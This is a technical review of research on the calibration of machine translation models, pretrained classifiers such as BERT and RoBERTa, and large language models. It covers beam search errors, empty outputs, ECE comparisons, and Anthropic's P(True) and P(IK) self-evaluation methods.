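Ott and colleagues traced much of the harm from wide beams to errors in the training data. In 1.1% to 2.0% of the training pairs, the translation was mostly a copy of the source sentence. The model therefore gives a low probability to starting a French sentence with the first English word, but after about three copied words it is almost certain that the copying will continue. A narrow beam drops the copy at the first step, while a wide beam keeps it long enough for it to outscore the real translations. On clean data, quality improved as the beam widened. When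 they added copies to 1% of a clean training set, BLEU fell by 3.3 points with a beam of 20. With 10% copies, it fell by more than half for every beam wider than one.

*Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (Kumar and Sarawagi, 2019) found miscalibrated token probabilities in six published models. Five were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one token at a time, and one was a Transformer. At each step, Kumar and Sarawagi gave the model the correct previous tokens and checked its prediction of the next one. They adapted expected calibration error (ECE) to cover all candidate tokens, not just the most probable, and it ranged from 2.9% to 9.8%. The five recurrent models were overconfident, and the Transformer, which was trained with label smoothing, was slightly underconfident.

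The worst-calibrated token was the one that marks the end of a sentence. When one English–German model gave this token a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, the sentence ended there only 60% of the time.

Overestimating the probability that a sentence ends can shorten translations. Suppose a model has correctly written the first half of a sentence. The true probability that the sentence ends here is 0.05, but the model gives the end token 0.20. It gives the correct next word 0.70, and then 0.80 to each of the seven remaining tokens, including the end token.

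1. A beam of one takes the next word, because 0.70 is more than 0.20, and goes on to write the full sentence. From the halfway point, the probability of the full sentence is 0.70 × 0.8⁷ = 0.15.
2. A beam of two also keeps the truncated sentence, which is now complete and stays at 0.20.
3. The longer candidate loses a fifth of its probability with each new token, going from 0.70 to 0.56, 0.45, 0.36, 0.29, 0.23 and 0.18.
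4. The truncated sentence is now the most probable candidate, so the search stops and returns it.

If the model had given the end token 0.05 and the next word 0.80, the full sentence would have had a probability of 0.17, and the search would not have chosen the truncated one at any beam width. The wider search worked correctly in both cases, but in the first the probabilities it compared were wrong.

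Kumar and Sarawagi's correction replaces the single temperature with one that varies from token to token, depending on the token's probability and on how widely the model spreads its attention, the weights that show which source words it is using. A separate term lowers the probability of ending the sentence while much of the source has received little attention. The correction cut the ECE of an English–Vietnamese model from 9.8% to 3.5% and raised its BLEU by 0.4. A single temperature reduced ECE almost as much, to 3.8%, but lowered BLEU by 0.2. A temperature can change a translation system's output, unlike a classifier's, because the system compares products of many probabilities and the temperature can change their ranking.

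The correction reduced the harm from wide beams in five of the six models but didn't remove it. Widening the English–Vietnamese model's beam from 10 to 80 lowered its score by 0.7 BLEU points before the correction and 0.4 after it. The researchers measured this on the development set, which they had also used in part to fit the correction, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new text.

The explanation about the end token doesn't account for their Transformer's results. The model gave that token too little probability, yet it lost the most from a wider beam, 1.2 BLEU points when the beam widened from 4 to 12, so something else must also favour short outputs.

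### When the most probable translation is empty

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a way to find the single most probable translation. Adding a token cannot raise a sentence's probability, so their program abandons any partial translation that is less probable than the best complete one found so far. The program is too slow for everyday use, but they ran it on a Transformer translating 2,169 English sentences into German.

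| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of 1 | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, including nearly every source sentence longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end token. With a stronger Transformer, the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8% of sentences. Beam search gives usable translations partly because it usually fails to find the most probable output.

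Forbidding very short outputs didn't solve the problem, because exact search then tended to return translations only slightly longer than the minimum. Stahlberg and Byrne also fixed the length to that of the human translation, which was feasible for roughly half of the test set. On those sentences, exact search scored 37.9 and a beam of 10 scored 37.0. The model's probabilities could therefore rank translations of the same length reasonably well, and were unreliable mainly for comparing translations of different lengths.

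Label smoothing strengthens translation models' preference for empty outputs. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) found that it lowers the probability of each token in the human translation by about five percentage points. Over 30 tokens, a drop from 0.95 to 0.90 per token cuts the sentence's probability from 0.21 to 0.04. The other cause was using the same end token for sentences of every length. When the researchers used different end tokens for different lengths, the models stopped preferring empty translations.

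*Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) explains why label smoothing can still improve ECE. The usual ECE considers only the most probable token at each step, and the end token is almost never the most probable at the start of a sentence. A model can therefore have good token calibration while giving an empty output a higher probability than a full sentence.

Ranking an empty translation first may not be a calibration failure. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) argues that a correct model's most probable output could be very short, and Ott and colleagues had made a similar point about copies of the source sentence. Suppose one training pair in a thousand has an empty translation, and a long sentence has thousands of good translations, each with a probability below 0.001. A perfectly calibrated model would rank the empty translation first but produce it only about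 once in a thousand random samples. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the empty translation ranked first for 51.8% of sentences, which doesn't show that its probability was too high. But their result is a strong reason not to treat the most probable sentence as the best one.

### Calibration on the model's own output

Kumar and Sarawagi gave their models the correct previous tokens, as developers do in training. In use, a model continues from its own earlier tokens, which may be wrong. In *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Wang, Tu and colleagues measured both cases for Transformers trained with label smoothing. On English–German, the ECE was 1.39% with the correct previous tokens and 15.83% with the model's own. It was also higher with the model's own tokens on English–Japanese and Chinese–English.

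To decide which tokens in the model's output were right, they used a program that finds the smallest set of edits that turns the output into the human translation, and counted tokens that needed no edit as correct. This method marks good synonyms as errors, so it makes the model look more overconfident than it is. Ott and colleagues' data suggest how large the effect could be. On their 500 French sentences, the system's BLEU was 41.6 against one human translation and 81.5 against ten. Part of the 15.83% therefore comes from using a single reference translation.

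Comparisons between models that face the same test are more reliable. On English–German, the ways of training gave these results:

| Training | ECE | BLEU, beam of 10 | BLEU, beam of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label smoothing or dropout | 25.49% | 23.03 | 22.90 |
| Dropout only | 20.75% | 27.52 | 26.93 |
| Label smoothing and dropout | 14.26% | 27.65 | 27.68 |
| Graduated smoothing and dropout | 5.07% | 27.76 | 28.07 |

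The researchers' own method, graduated smoothing, first runs a model trained with ordinary smoothing over the training data. It then trains again with strong smoothing on tokens that had a confidence above 0.7, none on those below 0.3 and the usual amount on the rest. This cut the ECE by almost two-thirds. BLEU improved by only 0.11 points with the narrow beam, but by 0.39 with the wide one, where bad probabilities do more damage.

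Larger models were again somewhat worse calibrated. Making both halves of the network wider raised the ECE from 14.26% to 16.09%. Widening only the encoder, which reads the source sentence, raised it to 14.83% and gave better translations than widening both.

### From translation to language models

Today's language models also write one token at a time, so they have the same gap between token and sentence confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the usual adjustment for length, which takes the T-th root of the probability of a sentence with T tokens. For the 20-token sentence at the start of this section, the adjustment turns 0.12 back into 0.9. The adjusted figure allows comparisons between answers of different lengths, but it is an average token probability, so 90% of such answers need not be right. Stahlberg and Byrne had earlier objected to a similar adjustment in translation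 because probability theory doesn't justify it. With that adjustment, exact search stopped returning very short translations, but its translations still scored slightly below those from ordinary beam search.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that automated systems built on language models can take very low-probability actions, which standard calibration measures don't detect. An end token at the start of a translation is a rare event of this kind.

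Translation researchers also developed quality estimation, in which a separate model predicts how good a translation is without a human translation for comparison. This provides a confidence signal that doesn't come from the translation model's own probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it to show that a field can report confidence for generated text, though they say translation papers rarely report it alongside BLEU. Their paper makes an argument and contains no experiments. They also regard calibration of open-ended text as unsolved, because there is often no single correct answer whose probability a researcher could measure.

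Estimates of translation quality need calibrating as well. In *Exploring Prediction Uncertainty in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Beck, Specia and Cohn (2016) objected that researchers judged quality estimation systems only on single predicted scores. They proposed models that predict a range of likely scores, which helps when overestimating a translation's quality is worse than underestimating it, or the reverse.

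## Were pretrained language models better calibrated?

The translation models that Kumar and Sarawagi tested learned from pairs of translated sentences. From about 2018, researchers who built text classifiers increasingly started from a model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. The best known was BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words. To turn BERT into a classifier, a developer adds a small output layer and fine-tunes the whole network on labelled examples. The model then outputs a softmax over a few categories, as an image classifier does. BERT has about 110 million weights, so by the 2017 findings on network size it should have been badly overconfident.

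### BERT and RoBERTa on familiar and unfamiliar data

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested BERT and RoBERTa, a model of the same size pretrained for longer on more text. For each of three tasks, they fine-tuned the models on one dataset, then tested them on a held-out part of that dataset and on a different, harder one.

- In natural language inference, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The familiar data came from SNLI, a set of sentences based on image captions, and the unfamiliar data from MNLI, which covers many kinds of speech and writing.
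- In paraphrase detection, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same. The familiar data were questions from the website Quora, and the unfamiliar data were tweets.
- In commonsense reasoning, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. The familiar dataset was SWAG. The unfamiliar one was HellaSWAG, which its developers designed to be hard for pretrained models.

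For comparison, Desai and Durrett trained two older networks, DA (382,000 weights) and ESIM (4 million). These used pretrained word vectors but had no other pretraining. The table gives the ECE before any correction, first on familiar data and then on unfamiliar data.

| Model | Inference | Paraphrase | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 1.0%, 8.8% | 3.4%, 9.8% | 6.0%, 40.4% |
| ESIM | 1.3%, 12.8% | 3.7%, 8.4% | 7.0%, 19.6% |
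| BERT | 2.5%, 7.0% | 2.7%, 8.5% | 2.5%, 12.6% |
| RoBERTa | 1.9%, 3.6% | 2.3%, 9.6% | 1.8%, 11.9% |

On familiar data, the pretrained models' calibration error never exceeded 2.7 points. Desai and Durrett also report that their error on unfamiliar data was up to 3.5 times lower than the older networks', which matches the gap between ESIM and RoBERTa on inference, the best case. On the tweets, the pretrained models did no better than ESIM, and on familiar inference data both older networks had a lower ECE than BERT or RoBERTa. RoBERTa answered only 42% of the HellaSWAG questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%, and its ECE of 12% there is poor calibration.

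The older networks differ from BERT in size and design as well as in pretraining, so this comparison can't show that pretraining caused the improvement. Comparing RoBERTa with BERT is a cleaner test because they have the same architecture. RoBERTa had the lower ECE on all three familiar datasets and on two of the three unfamiliar ones. For image models, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compared a pretrained Vision Transformer with networks trained from scratch and also attributed the Transformer's better calibration to pretraining, not size.

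### Temperature scaling and label smoothing

Desai and Durrett fitted a temperature for each model on familiar held-out data. This lowered RoBERTa's ECE on that data to between 0.8% and 0.9%, and BERT's to between 0.9% and 1.1%. The same temperatures helped much less on unfamiliar data, except in natural language inference, where RoBERTa's ECE fell from 3.6% to 1.5%. On HellaSWAG, RoBERTa's ECE fell only from 11.9% to 11.2%, and BERT's rose slightly. The fitted temperatures were between 1.0 and 1.4, but the best ones for the tweets and HellaSWAG would have been between 2.8 and 3.6. A developer would need labelled examples of the new data to find those temperatures.

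Label smoothing had the opposite pattern. With a target of 0.9 for the right answer, it raised the ECE on familiar data to between 6% and 10%, and adding temperature scaling raised it further. On unfamiliar data it lowered the ECE in five of six cases, and RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG dropped from 11.9% to 2.1%. This is probably the effect that Hekler and colleagues later saw in underconfident image networks. Label smoothing helps when the underconfidence it causes is about as large as the overconfidence caused by unfamiliar data. In the sixth case, RoBERTa on the unfamiliar inference data, the ECE was already only 3.6%, and label smoothing raised it to 4.5%.

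### Does size matter for pretrained models?

Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, compared five BERT models that differ only in size, from 2 layers and 4 million weights to 12 layers and 110 million. On data from the same domain as the training data, size made no consistent difference. On SNLI, ECE was 2.6% for the smallest model, 4.5% for the second-largest and 2.7% for the largest, and temperature scaling brought them all to between 0.8% and 1.4%. Two of the six test sets had only 532 and 911 sentences, so differences of one or two points on those sets may be due to chance.

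When Dan and Roth fine-tuned models of different sizes on SNLI and tested them on MNLI, the smallest had an ECE of 19.6% and the largest 7.3%. The smallest was also less accurate, at 48% against 70% for the largest. Label smoothing cut the smallest model's ECE to 3.7% and raised its accuracy to 57%. On the tweets, all the models had ECEs between 7.6% and 10.0%.

They also tested ALBERT, which has as many layers as the largest BERT but only 12 million weights, because every layer uses the same ones. Its ECE was 0.9% on SNLI and 1.0% on the Quora questions, lower than the full-size BERT's on both. The number of weights was therefore a poor guide to calibration in these tests.

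Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, ran a broader comparison of five families of pretrained model, testing a smaller version (110 to 140 million weights) and a larger one (about 340 million) of each. The larger versions were slightly worse calibrated on familiar data but better calibrated on unfamiliar data, much as Minderer and colleagues had found for image models. On commonsense reasoning, however, the larger versions were clearly better calibrated on familiar data too. Deep ensembles helped less than they had in image classification. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ensemble members made similar mistakes because they all started from the same pretrained weights.

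### Generative models answering questions

All of these models chose from a fixed set of labels. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) studied models that produce answers as text. It mainly tested T5, which Google had trained to restore missing stretches of web text, and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 already fine-tuned on many question-answering datasets. Most of the tests used versions with 3 billion weights.

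To get a confidence, Jiang and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each candidate answer, then divided by the total for all the candidates:

confidence(Y) = P(Y | question) / Σ P(Y′ | question)

If the four options in a multiple-choice question have probabilities of 0.020, 0.010, 0.006 and 0.004, the model's confidence in its top answer is 0.020/0.040, or 0.5. For questions whose answer is a phrase in a given passage, a program first picked five likely phrases as candidates. The researchers left out questions with free-form answers because they found it hard to judge whether a differently worded answer was right.

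They tested the models on several multiple-choice datasets, a harder multiple-choice set covering many fields, and questions about passages. Each table cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Model | Multiple choice | Harder multiple choice | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 31.3%, 23.1% | 26.8%, 24.8% | 19.1%, 16.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 76.9%, 9.5% | 43.7%, 22.2% | 40.1%, 11.4% |
| UnifiedQA, softmax tuning | 76.7%, 6.5% | 43.3%, 16.1% | 39.4%, 11.0% |
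| UnifiedQA, margin tuning | 76.9%, 5.7% | 43.1%, 14.4% | 39.1%, 11.2% |

Jiang and colleagues asked whether such models are well calibrated, and their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". Most of the confidences were close to 0 or 1. When the question was which process produces oxygen and sugar, UnifiedQA gave respiration a probability of 1.00 and photosynthesis, the correct answer, 0.00.

Two of the fixes in the table fine-tune the model further. Softmax tuning applies the log loss to the confidence defined above, so the model learns to divide its probability among the candidates. Margin tuning penalises the model until the right candidate's log probability exceeds every other candidate's by a fixed amount. The other fixes don't change the model's weights. Temperature scaling was the most effective of these on the harder questions, where it cut the ECE of the margin-tuned model from 14.4%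 to 7.5%. The researchers also trained decision trees to predict correctness from the confidence, the spread of probability over the candidates and the length of the text, and tried adding the opening sentences of a relevant Wikipedia article to the question.

Another fix accounted for different wordings of the same answer. For one question, the right answer, "devoted", had a probability of 0.04, while its near-synonym "dedicated" had 0.94. Jiang and colleagues translated each candidate answer into German and back to get up to five phrasings, then added up the probabilities of those phrasings. This lowered the margin-tuned model's ECE from 5.7% to 5.1%, and from 14.4% to 12.2% on the harder questions.

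Combining margin tuning, temperature scaling, rephrasing and the Wikipedia text cut the ECE on the ordinary multiple-choice questions from 9.5% to 4.4%, but it made the model underconfident in its highest-confidence answers. The researchers had fitted the temperature on other datasets and got 1.35, but the best value was 1.13. Nothing helped much on the passage questions, where the best ECE was 10.3%.

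Larger models were better calibrated here. The 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA had an ECE of 6.7% on ordinary multiple choice and 17.5% on the harder questions. Two smaller models, BART and GPT-2, had ECEs of 16.6% and 24.3% on ordinary multiple choice after the same fine-tuning.

### Confidence that keeps rising

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, disputed the good results for classifiers as well. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and a small T5 on sentiment, inference, news and topic datasets, varying one factor at a time, such as the number of training examples, the number of steps or model size.

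They describe two phases of training. At first the model is still learning the task, so accuracy and confidence both change, and the ECE rises or falls depending on which grows faster. Later, accuracy levels off but confidence keeps rising, so the ECE rises too. Larger models and pretrained models fit the training data better, so they move further through these phases. On a set of questions from Yahoo, for example, accuracy had stopped improving in larger versions of T5, and increasing their size further only made them more confident.

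Confidence on wrong answers rose throughout training, which Chen and colleagues regard as the main problem. Their fine-tuned T5 answered 86.5% of MNLI questions correctly, but its average confidence was 94.9% overall and 84% on the questions it got wrong. They conclude that pretrained models "don't learn to become calibrated" in training.

The rise in ECE supports that conclusion, but the confidence on wrong answers doesn't, because a calibrated model can still be very confident when it is wrong. In Chen and colleagues' own results, T5's ECE on MNLI was only 2.8% after temperature scaling, but its confidence on wrong answers was still 74%. They are measuring discrimination, and the fixes they prefer improve discrimination but worsen calibration. One fix was to train a second T5 to predict whether the first one's answer was right. On Amazon food reviews, this cut the average confidence on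 wrong answers from 82% to 3%, but it also cut the confidence on right answers from 97% to 77% and raised the ECE from 4.9% to 20.7%.

Chen and colleagues also argue that Desai and Durrett's low ECEs on familiar data came from models that were accurate and nearly always confident. That might explain the low ECE on the inference data, where accuracy was about 90%, but it can't explain the one on SWAG, where BERT answered 79% of the questions correctly. If BERT had always been certain, its ECE there would have been about 21%, but the measured figure was 2.5%.

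### Why the verdicts differ

The studies do not all compute the ECE the same way, which makes their disagreement bigger. Desai and Durrett counted only the model's top answer, while Jiang and colleagues counted every candidate. A model that is always certain of its answer to four-option questions and is right 77% of the time has an ECE of 23% if only top answers count. If every candidate counts, a quarter of them have a confidence of 1 and an error of 23 points, and the rest have a confidence of 0 and are right 7.7% of the time, so the ECE is 0.25 × 23 + 0.75 × 7.7 = 11.5%. UnifiedQA, with about that accuracy, had an ECE of 9.5% by this second method, not much better than if it had been certain of everything. BERT had similar accuracy on SWAG, which also has four options, and did far better on the stricter top-answer measure.

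Unfamiliarity with the datasets did not put the generative models at a disadvantage either. After softmax tuning, UnifiedQA's ECE was 8.4% on the group of datasets it had just trained on and 6.5% on the others.

The length of fine-tuning is a good explanation for the disagreement between Chen and colleagues and Desai and Durrett. Desai and Durrett trained for at most three passes through the data and stopped early if results on held-out data got worse. When Chen and colleagues varied only the number of training steps, calibration deteriorated once accuracy had levelled off. Pretrained models also seem to start out well calibrated. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) found RoBERTa well calibrated at filling in missing words before any fine-tuning. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found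 ECEs below 10% for next-token predictions in a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. But too much fine-tuning can't fully explain T5's poor calibration, since fine-tuning it on questions cut its ECE on ordinary multiple choice from 23.1% to 9.5%.

The best-supported explanation for T5's poor calibration is that Jiang and colleagues scored a different probability from the one its training optimised. Training a BERT classifier minimises the log loss on its label probabilities, the same probabilities used to compute the ECE. UnifiedQA's training minimised the log loss on each token of the right answer, out of the whole vocabulary, and never compared the candidate answers. When Jiang and colleagues trained on the candidates directly, the ECE fell by about a third with softmax tuning and 40% with margin tuning. However, they didn't give UnifiedQA the same amount of extra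 training with its original loss, so some of the gain might have come from the extra training. The remaining ECE of 5.7% was still high for a measure that counts every candidate. Variation in wording accounts for only a little of it, judging by the small gain from adding up the probabilities of rephrased answers.

A model can look overconfident or underconfident depending on which probability researchers score. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) measured confidence as the probability of the option's letter, without dividing by the total for all the letters. Base models looked underconfident because they rarely begin an answer with a letter, and a few worked examples in the prompt corrected this.

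The evidence is weakest for the idea that generating text itself ruins calibration. Jiang and colleagues' models also chose answers from a list, and the researchers excluded questions that required free-form answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) later found that larger generative models, prompted without fine-tuning, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in the right format.

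## Did large language models know what they knew?

Developers had to fine-tune models such as BERT and T5 on labelled examples before the models did a task well. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion weights, could often do a task without fine-tuning. The user writes a prompt with a question and perhaps a few solved examples, and the model continues the text. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the model's probabilities come straight from pretraining, without the step-by-step rise in confidence that Chen and colleagues saw during fine-tuning.

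### Exam questions for GPT-3 and Gopher

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3 on multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, a test now known as MMLU. Each prompt listed four lettered options and ended with "Answer:". The researchers looked at the probabilities GPT-3 gave to A, B, C and D as the next token and took the most probable letter as its answer. They then compared its average confidence with its accuracy in each subject.

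Hendrycks and colleagues called GPT-3 "uncalibrated". Without solved examples in the prompt, its confidence and accuracy on a subject differed by up to 24 points, and their correlation across subjects was 0.63. With five examples, the largest gap was 14 points and the correlation was 0.81. Some of the gap is chance, since the smallest subjects had only 100 questions, and with that few, luck alone typically moves accuracy by four or five points. A 24-point gap is far too big to be luck, but a 14-point gap is less clear-cut when it is the largest among 57 subjects. When asked how many chromosomes a human somatic cell contains, GPT-3 answered 23 with 97.5% confidence. The right answer is 46, in 23 pairs, and many of its other confident mistakes were also correct answers to slightly different questions.

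A year later DeepMind ran the same test on Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights. Gopher got 60.0% of the questions right and GPT-3 got 43.9%, both with five examples. DeepMind's report, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), plots one point per subject and concludes that Gopher "produces a calibrated prediction". It doesn't give a calibration error, so we can't tell how much better calibrated Gopher was than GPT-3.

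BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 450 contributors, allowed a broader comparison, with models from millions to hundreds of billions of weights. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of the contributors, calibration improved with scale but remained poor in absolute terms.

### Letters instead of sentences

The Gopher result prompted Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic to try several ways of posing multiple-choice questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports their tests on four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion weights. The best format listed the options with letters and asked only for the letter. One example asked for the first US president and offered Barack Obama as (A), George Washington as (B) and Michael Jackson as (C).

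Listing lettered options in the prompt matters because one answer can have many wordings. Suppose the prompt has no list, and the model gives a probability of 0.50 to "Washington", 0.35 to "George Washington" and 0.10 to longer versions such as "George Washington, the first US president". The right answer has a total probability of 0.95, but a researcher who scores only the exact words "George Washington" gets a confidence of 0.35. When the prompt lists the options, the whole 0.95 can go to "(B)". A letter is also a single token, so its probability doesn't shrink with answer length, as a product of many token probabilities would. BIG-bench's own format lists the choices without letters and requires the model to write out its answer in full, and the same models were worse calibrated in that format.

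When answer options were labelled with letters, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated across BIG-bench's multiple-choice tasks taken together. It was also well calibrated on MMLU, logic puzzles, questions about long passages, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and improved further when the prompt included five solved examples. Kadavath and colleagues drew these examples at random from the test sets, and for BIG-bench from the same task as the question. The examples therefore showed the model what kind of question to expect as well as how to format an answer. Users with a new kind of question may not have such examples.

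The researchers saw no clear relation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-bench tasks, which makes it less likely that the larger models were better calibrated just because they were right more often. Zhu and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in other model families. On a language-understanding test where every model scored only slightly better than guessing, ECE still fell steadily with size because the larger models were less confident. The effect of size was strong when models had to produce facts and mild when they predicted ordinary text, with exceptions in the LLaMA family.

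GPT-3's poor result on MMLU is hard to reconcile with these results. GPT-3 was more than three times as large as Anthropic's biggest model, and its prompts also had lettered options, so neither size nor format accounts for the difference. Part of the difference may come from how the two groups measured calibration. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.5 in both mathematics and politics, but is right 35% of the time in mathematics and 65% in politics. Hendrycks and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy subject by subject, so they would find a gap of 15 points in each. Anthropic's calibration curves pool all the subjects, so the two errors would cancel out. But Gopher looked calibrated subject by subject, so the models probably differed as well, perhaps because of their training data, though neither group tested this.

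Larger studies have since found that a fixed list of answers doesn't guarantee good calibration. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested 29 language models on factual relations with such lists. Most were overconfident, especially those trained, like BERT, to fill in missing words. The best-calibrated confidence estimates accounted for how a model's answer changed when the researchers reworded the statement.

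The gain from size also does not carry over easily to text that a model writes itself. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared base models' average uncertainty (entropy) at each step of their own writing with their average log loss on real text. The two should be equal in a calibrated model. The gap between them shrank with scale, but with an exponent of only −0.10, so doubling the scale removes about 7% of the gap. Cutting it to a tenth would take a ten-billion-fold increase in scale.

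### "None of the above"

A model can pick the best of several listed answers by comparing them, without knowing whether any of them is correct. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this by replacing the last option in each question with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell a lot, and the calibration of the changed option also got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" much too rarely, and including 20 examples in the prompt did not fix this. The change made some questions ambiguous or unanswerable, but the researchers considered it sensible for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

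This is the paper's strongest evidence against a generous reading of its multiple-choice results. A probability of 0.95 on "(B)" may mean only that (B) is far more likely than Obama or Michael Jackson, which is a weaker claim than a 95% chance of being true.

Asking about one answer at a time worked better. The researchers took the correct option and one random wrong option from each question, put each in a prompt as a "proposed answer", and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. They called the probability of "True" in this format P(True). On BIG-bench, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(True) was well calibrated except close to 0 and 1, where the model was overconfident.

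### Judging its own answers

GPT-3's token probabilities were better calibrated on some sets of open-ended questions than on others. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) reports an ECE of 3.8% on a set where GPT-3 answered 73.8% of the questions correctly, but 18.9% and 25.0% on two sets where its accuracy was 40.5% and 29.8%.

P(True) avoids the problem of wording. Kadavath and colleagues sampled an answer from the model, put it into a new prompt as the proposed answer, and measured the probability the model gave to "True". The model only had to choose between two letters, one for true and one for false, however long the answer was. They tested this on trivia questions, arithmetic, predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short Python programs.

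Judging sampled answers was harder than judging options from an exam, because a model samples answers it already finds plausible. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to sit near 50%, and nearly all the sampled arithmetic answers scored above 50%. When models of every size judged each other's answers, smaller models' answers were always easier to sort into right and wrong.

Two changes to the prompt improved P(True). Adding 20 solved examples brought it closer to the real frequencies but did little for the AUROC, so the examples mainly corrected the scale of the confidence. The other change was to show the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them. For the third US president, for instance, the prompt lists James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington as "brainstormed ideas", and then asks whether James Monroe is right.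 As in the multiple-choice setting, the model can compare the answer with alternatives, and it can also see that Jefferson came up twice. This helped considerably on short answers and less on programs and worked mathematics solutions. Together, the two changes gave the best Brier score on every task.

Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. The researchers infer that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. Brier scores show this less clearly because the smallest models got almost every program and mathematics problem wrong, and a model that gives every such answer a probability near zero gets an excellent score.

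The trend with size may not be general. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) applied similar methods to four open-weight models, one with only 3 billion weights, and to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It found no systematic relationship between a model's size and how well its judgments ranked right answers above wrong ones. These models are much newer and come from several developers, so the result doesn't contradict the 2022 trend within one family of base models, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from that trend.

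### Predicting whether it knows

P(True) applies to a particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues also wanted to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know".

They trained it as follows:

1. Take a trivia question and sample 30 answers from the model.
2. Count the right ones. If there are 20, add 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" to the training data, and 10 copies with the label "I don't know".
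3. Attach a new output to the network, and fine-tune the whole network with log loss to predict the label after the last token of the question.

Log loss is a proper score, so if 20 of a model's 30 sampled answers to a question are correct, the best P(IK) for that question is 20/30, or 0.67. The definition of P(IK) has a small flaw, which the researchers credit Owain Evans with pointing out. A model asked to name a composite number from 1 to 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks at random, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75 even if it doesn't know what a composite number is.

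P(IK) from the 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but not on other tasks. The table compares the model's AUROC and Brier score after training on trivia only and after training on four tasks (trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions). Neither training set included GSM8K.

| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
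|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows that a predictor can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. A predictor trained only on trivia ranked the arithmetic problems in almost the right order, yet its Brier score was more than four times what it became after training on arithmetic. On LAMBADA its probabilities were uniformly too low, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time. Most of the errors on new tasks were towards underconfidence. But on GSM8K, more varied training turned an underconfident predictor into an overconfident one.

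P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knew the answer, changed sensibly with information in the prompt, though the model had not been trained to do this. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Hints for mathematics problems also raised it, and it rose more when the prompt contained more of the hint. Hints that led to a wrong answer raised it less than good hints did, and hints for a different problem lowered it.

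### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

A predictor could do well on these tests without any information about the particular model, because obscure questions are hard for everyone and an article containing the answer makes a question easier for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that P(IK) may be learning how hard a question is in general, and they ran two experiments to test this.

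"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" compared two models, A and B, with the same design and 12 billion weights but different pretraining data. On the trivia test, A got 650 questions right that B got wrong, and B got 826 right that A got wrong. A's average P(IK), its predicted probability that it knew the answer, was 0.463 on the first group and 0.408 on the second. B's averages were 0.409 and 0.477. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have had the higher average on the same group. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, so some of the signal is specific to the model. But a difference of about 6 points is small, given that each model got every question in one group right and every question in the other wrong.

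In the other experiment, the researchers trained each model to predict the other's successes as well as its own. B was better than A at predicting B's successes, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. The two models were equally good at predicting A's successes, with an AUROC of 0.863.

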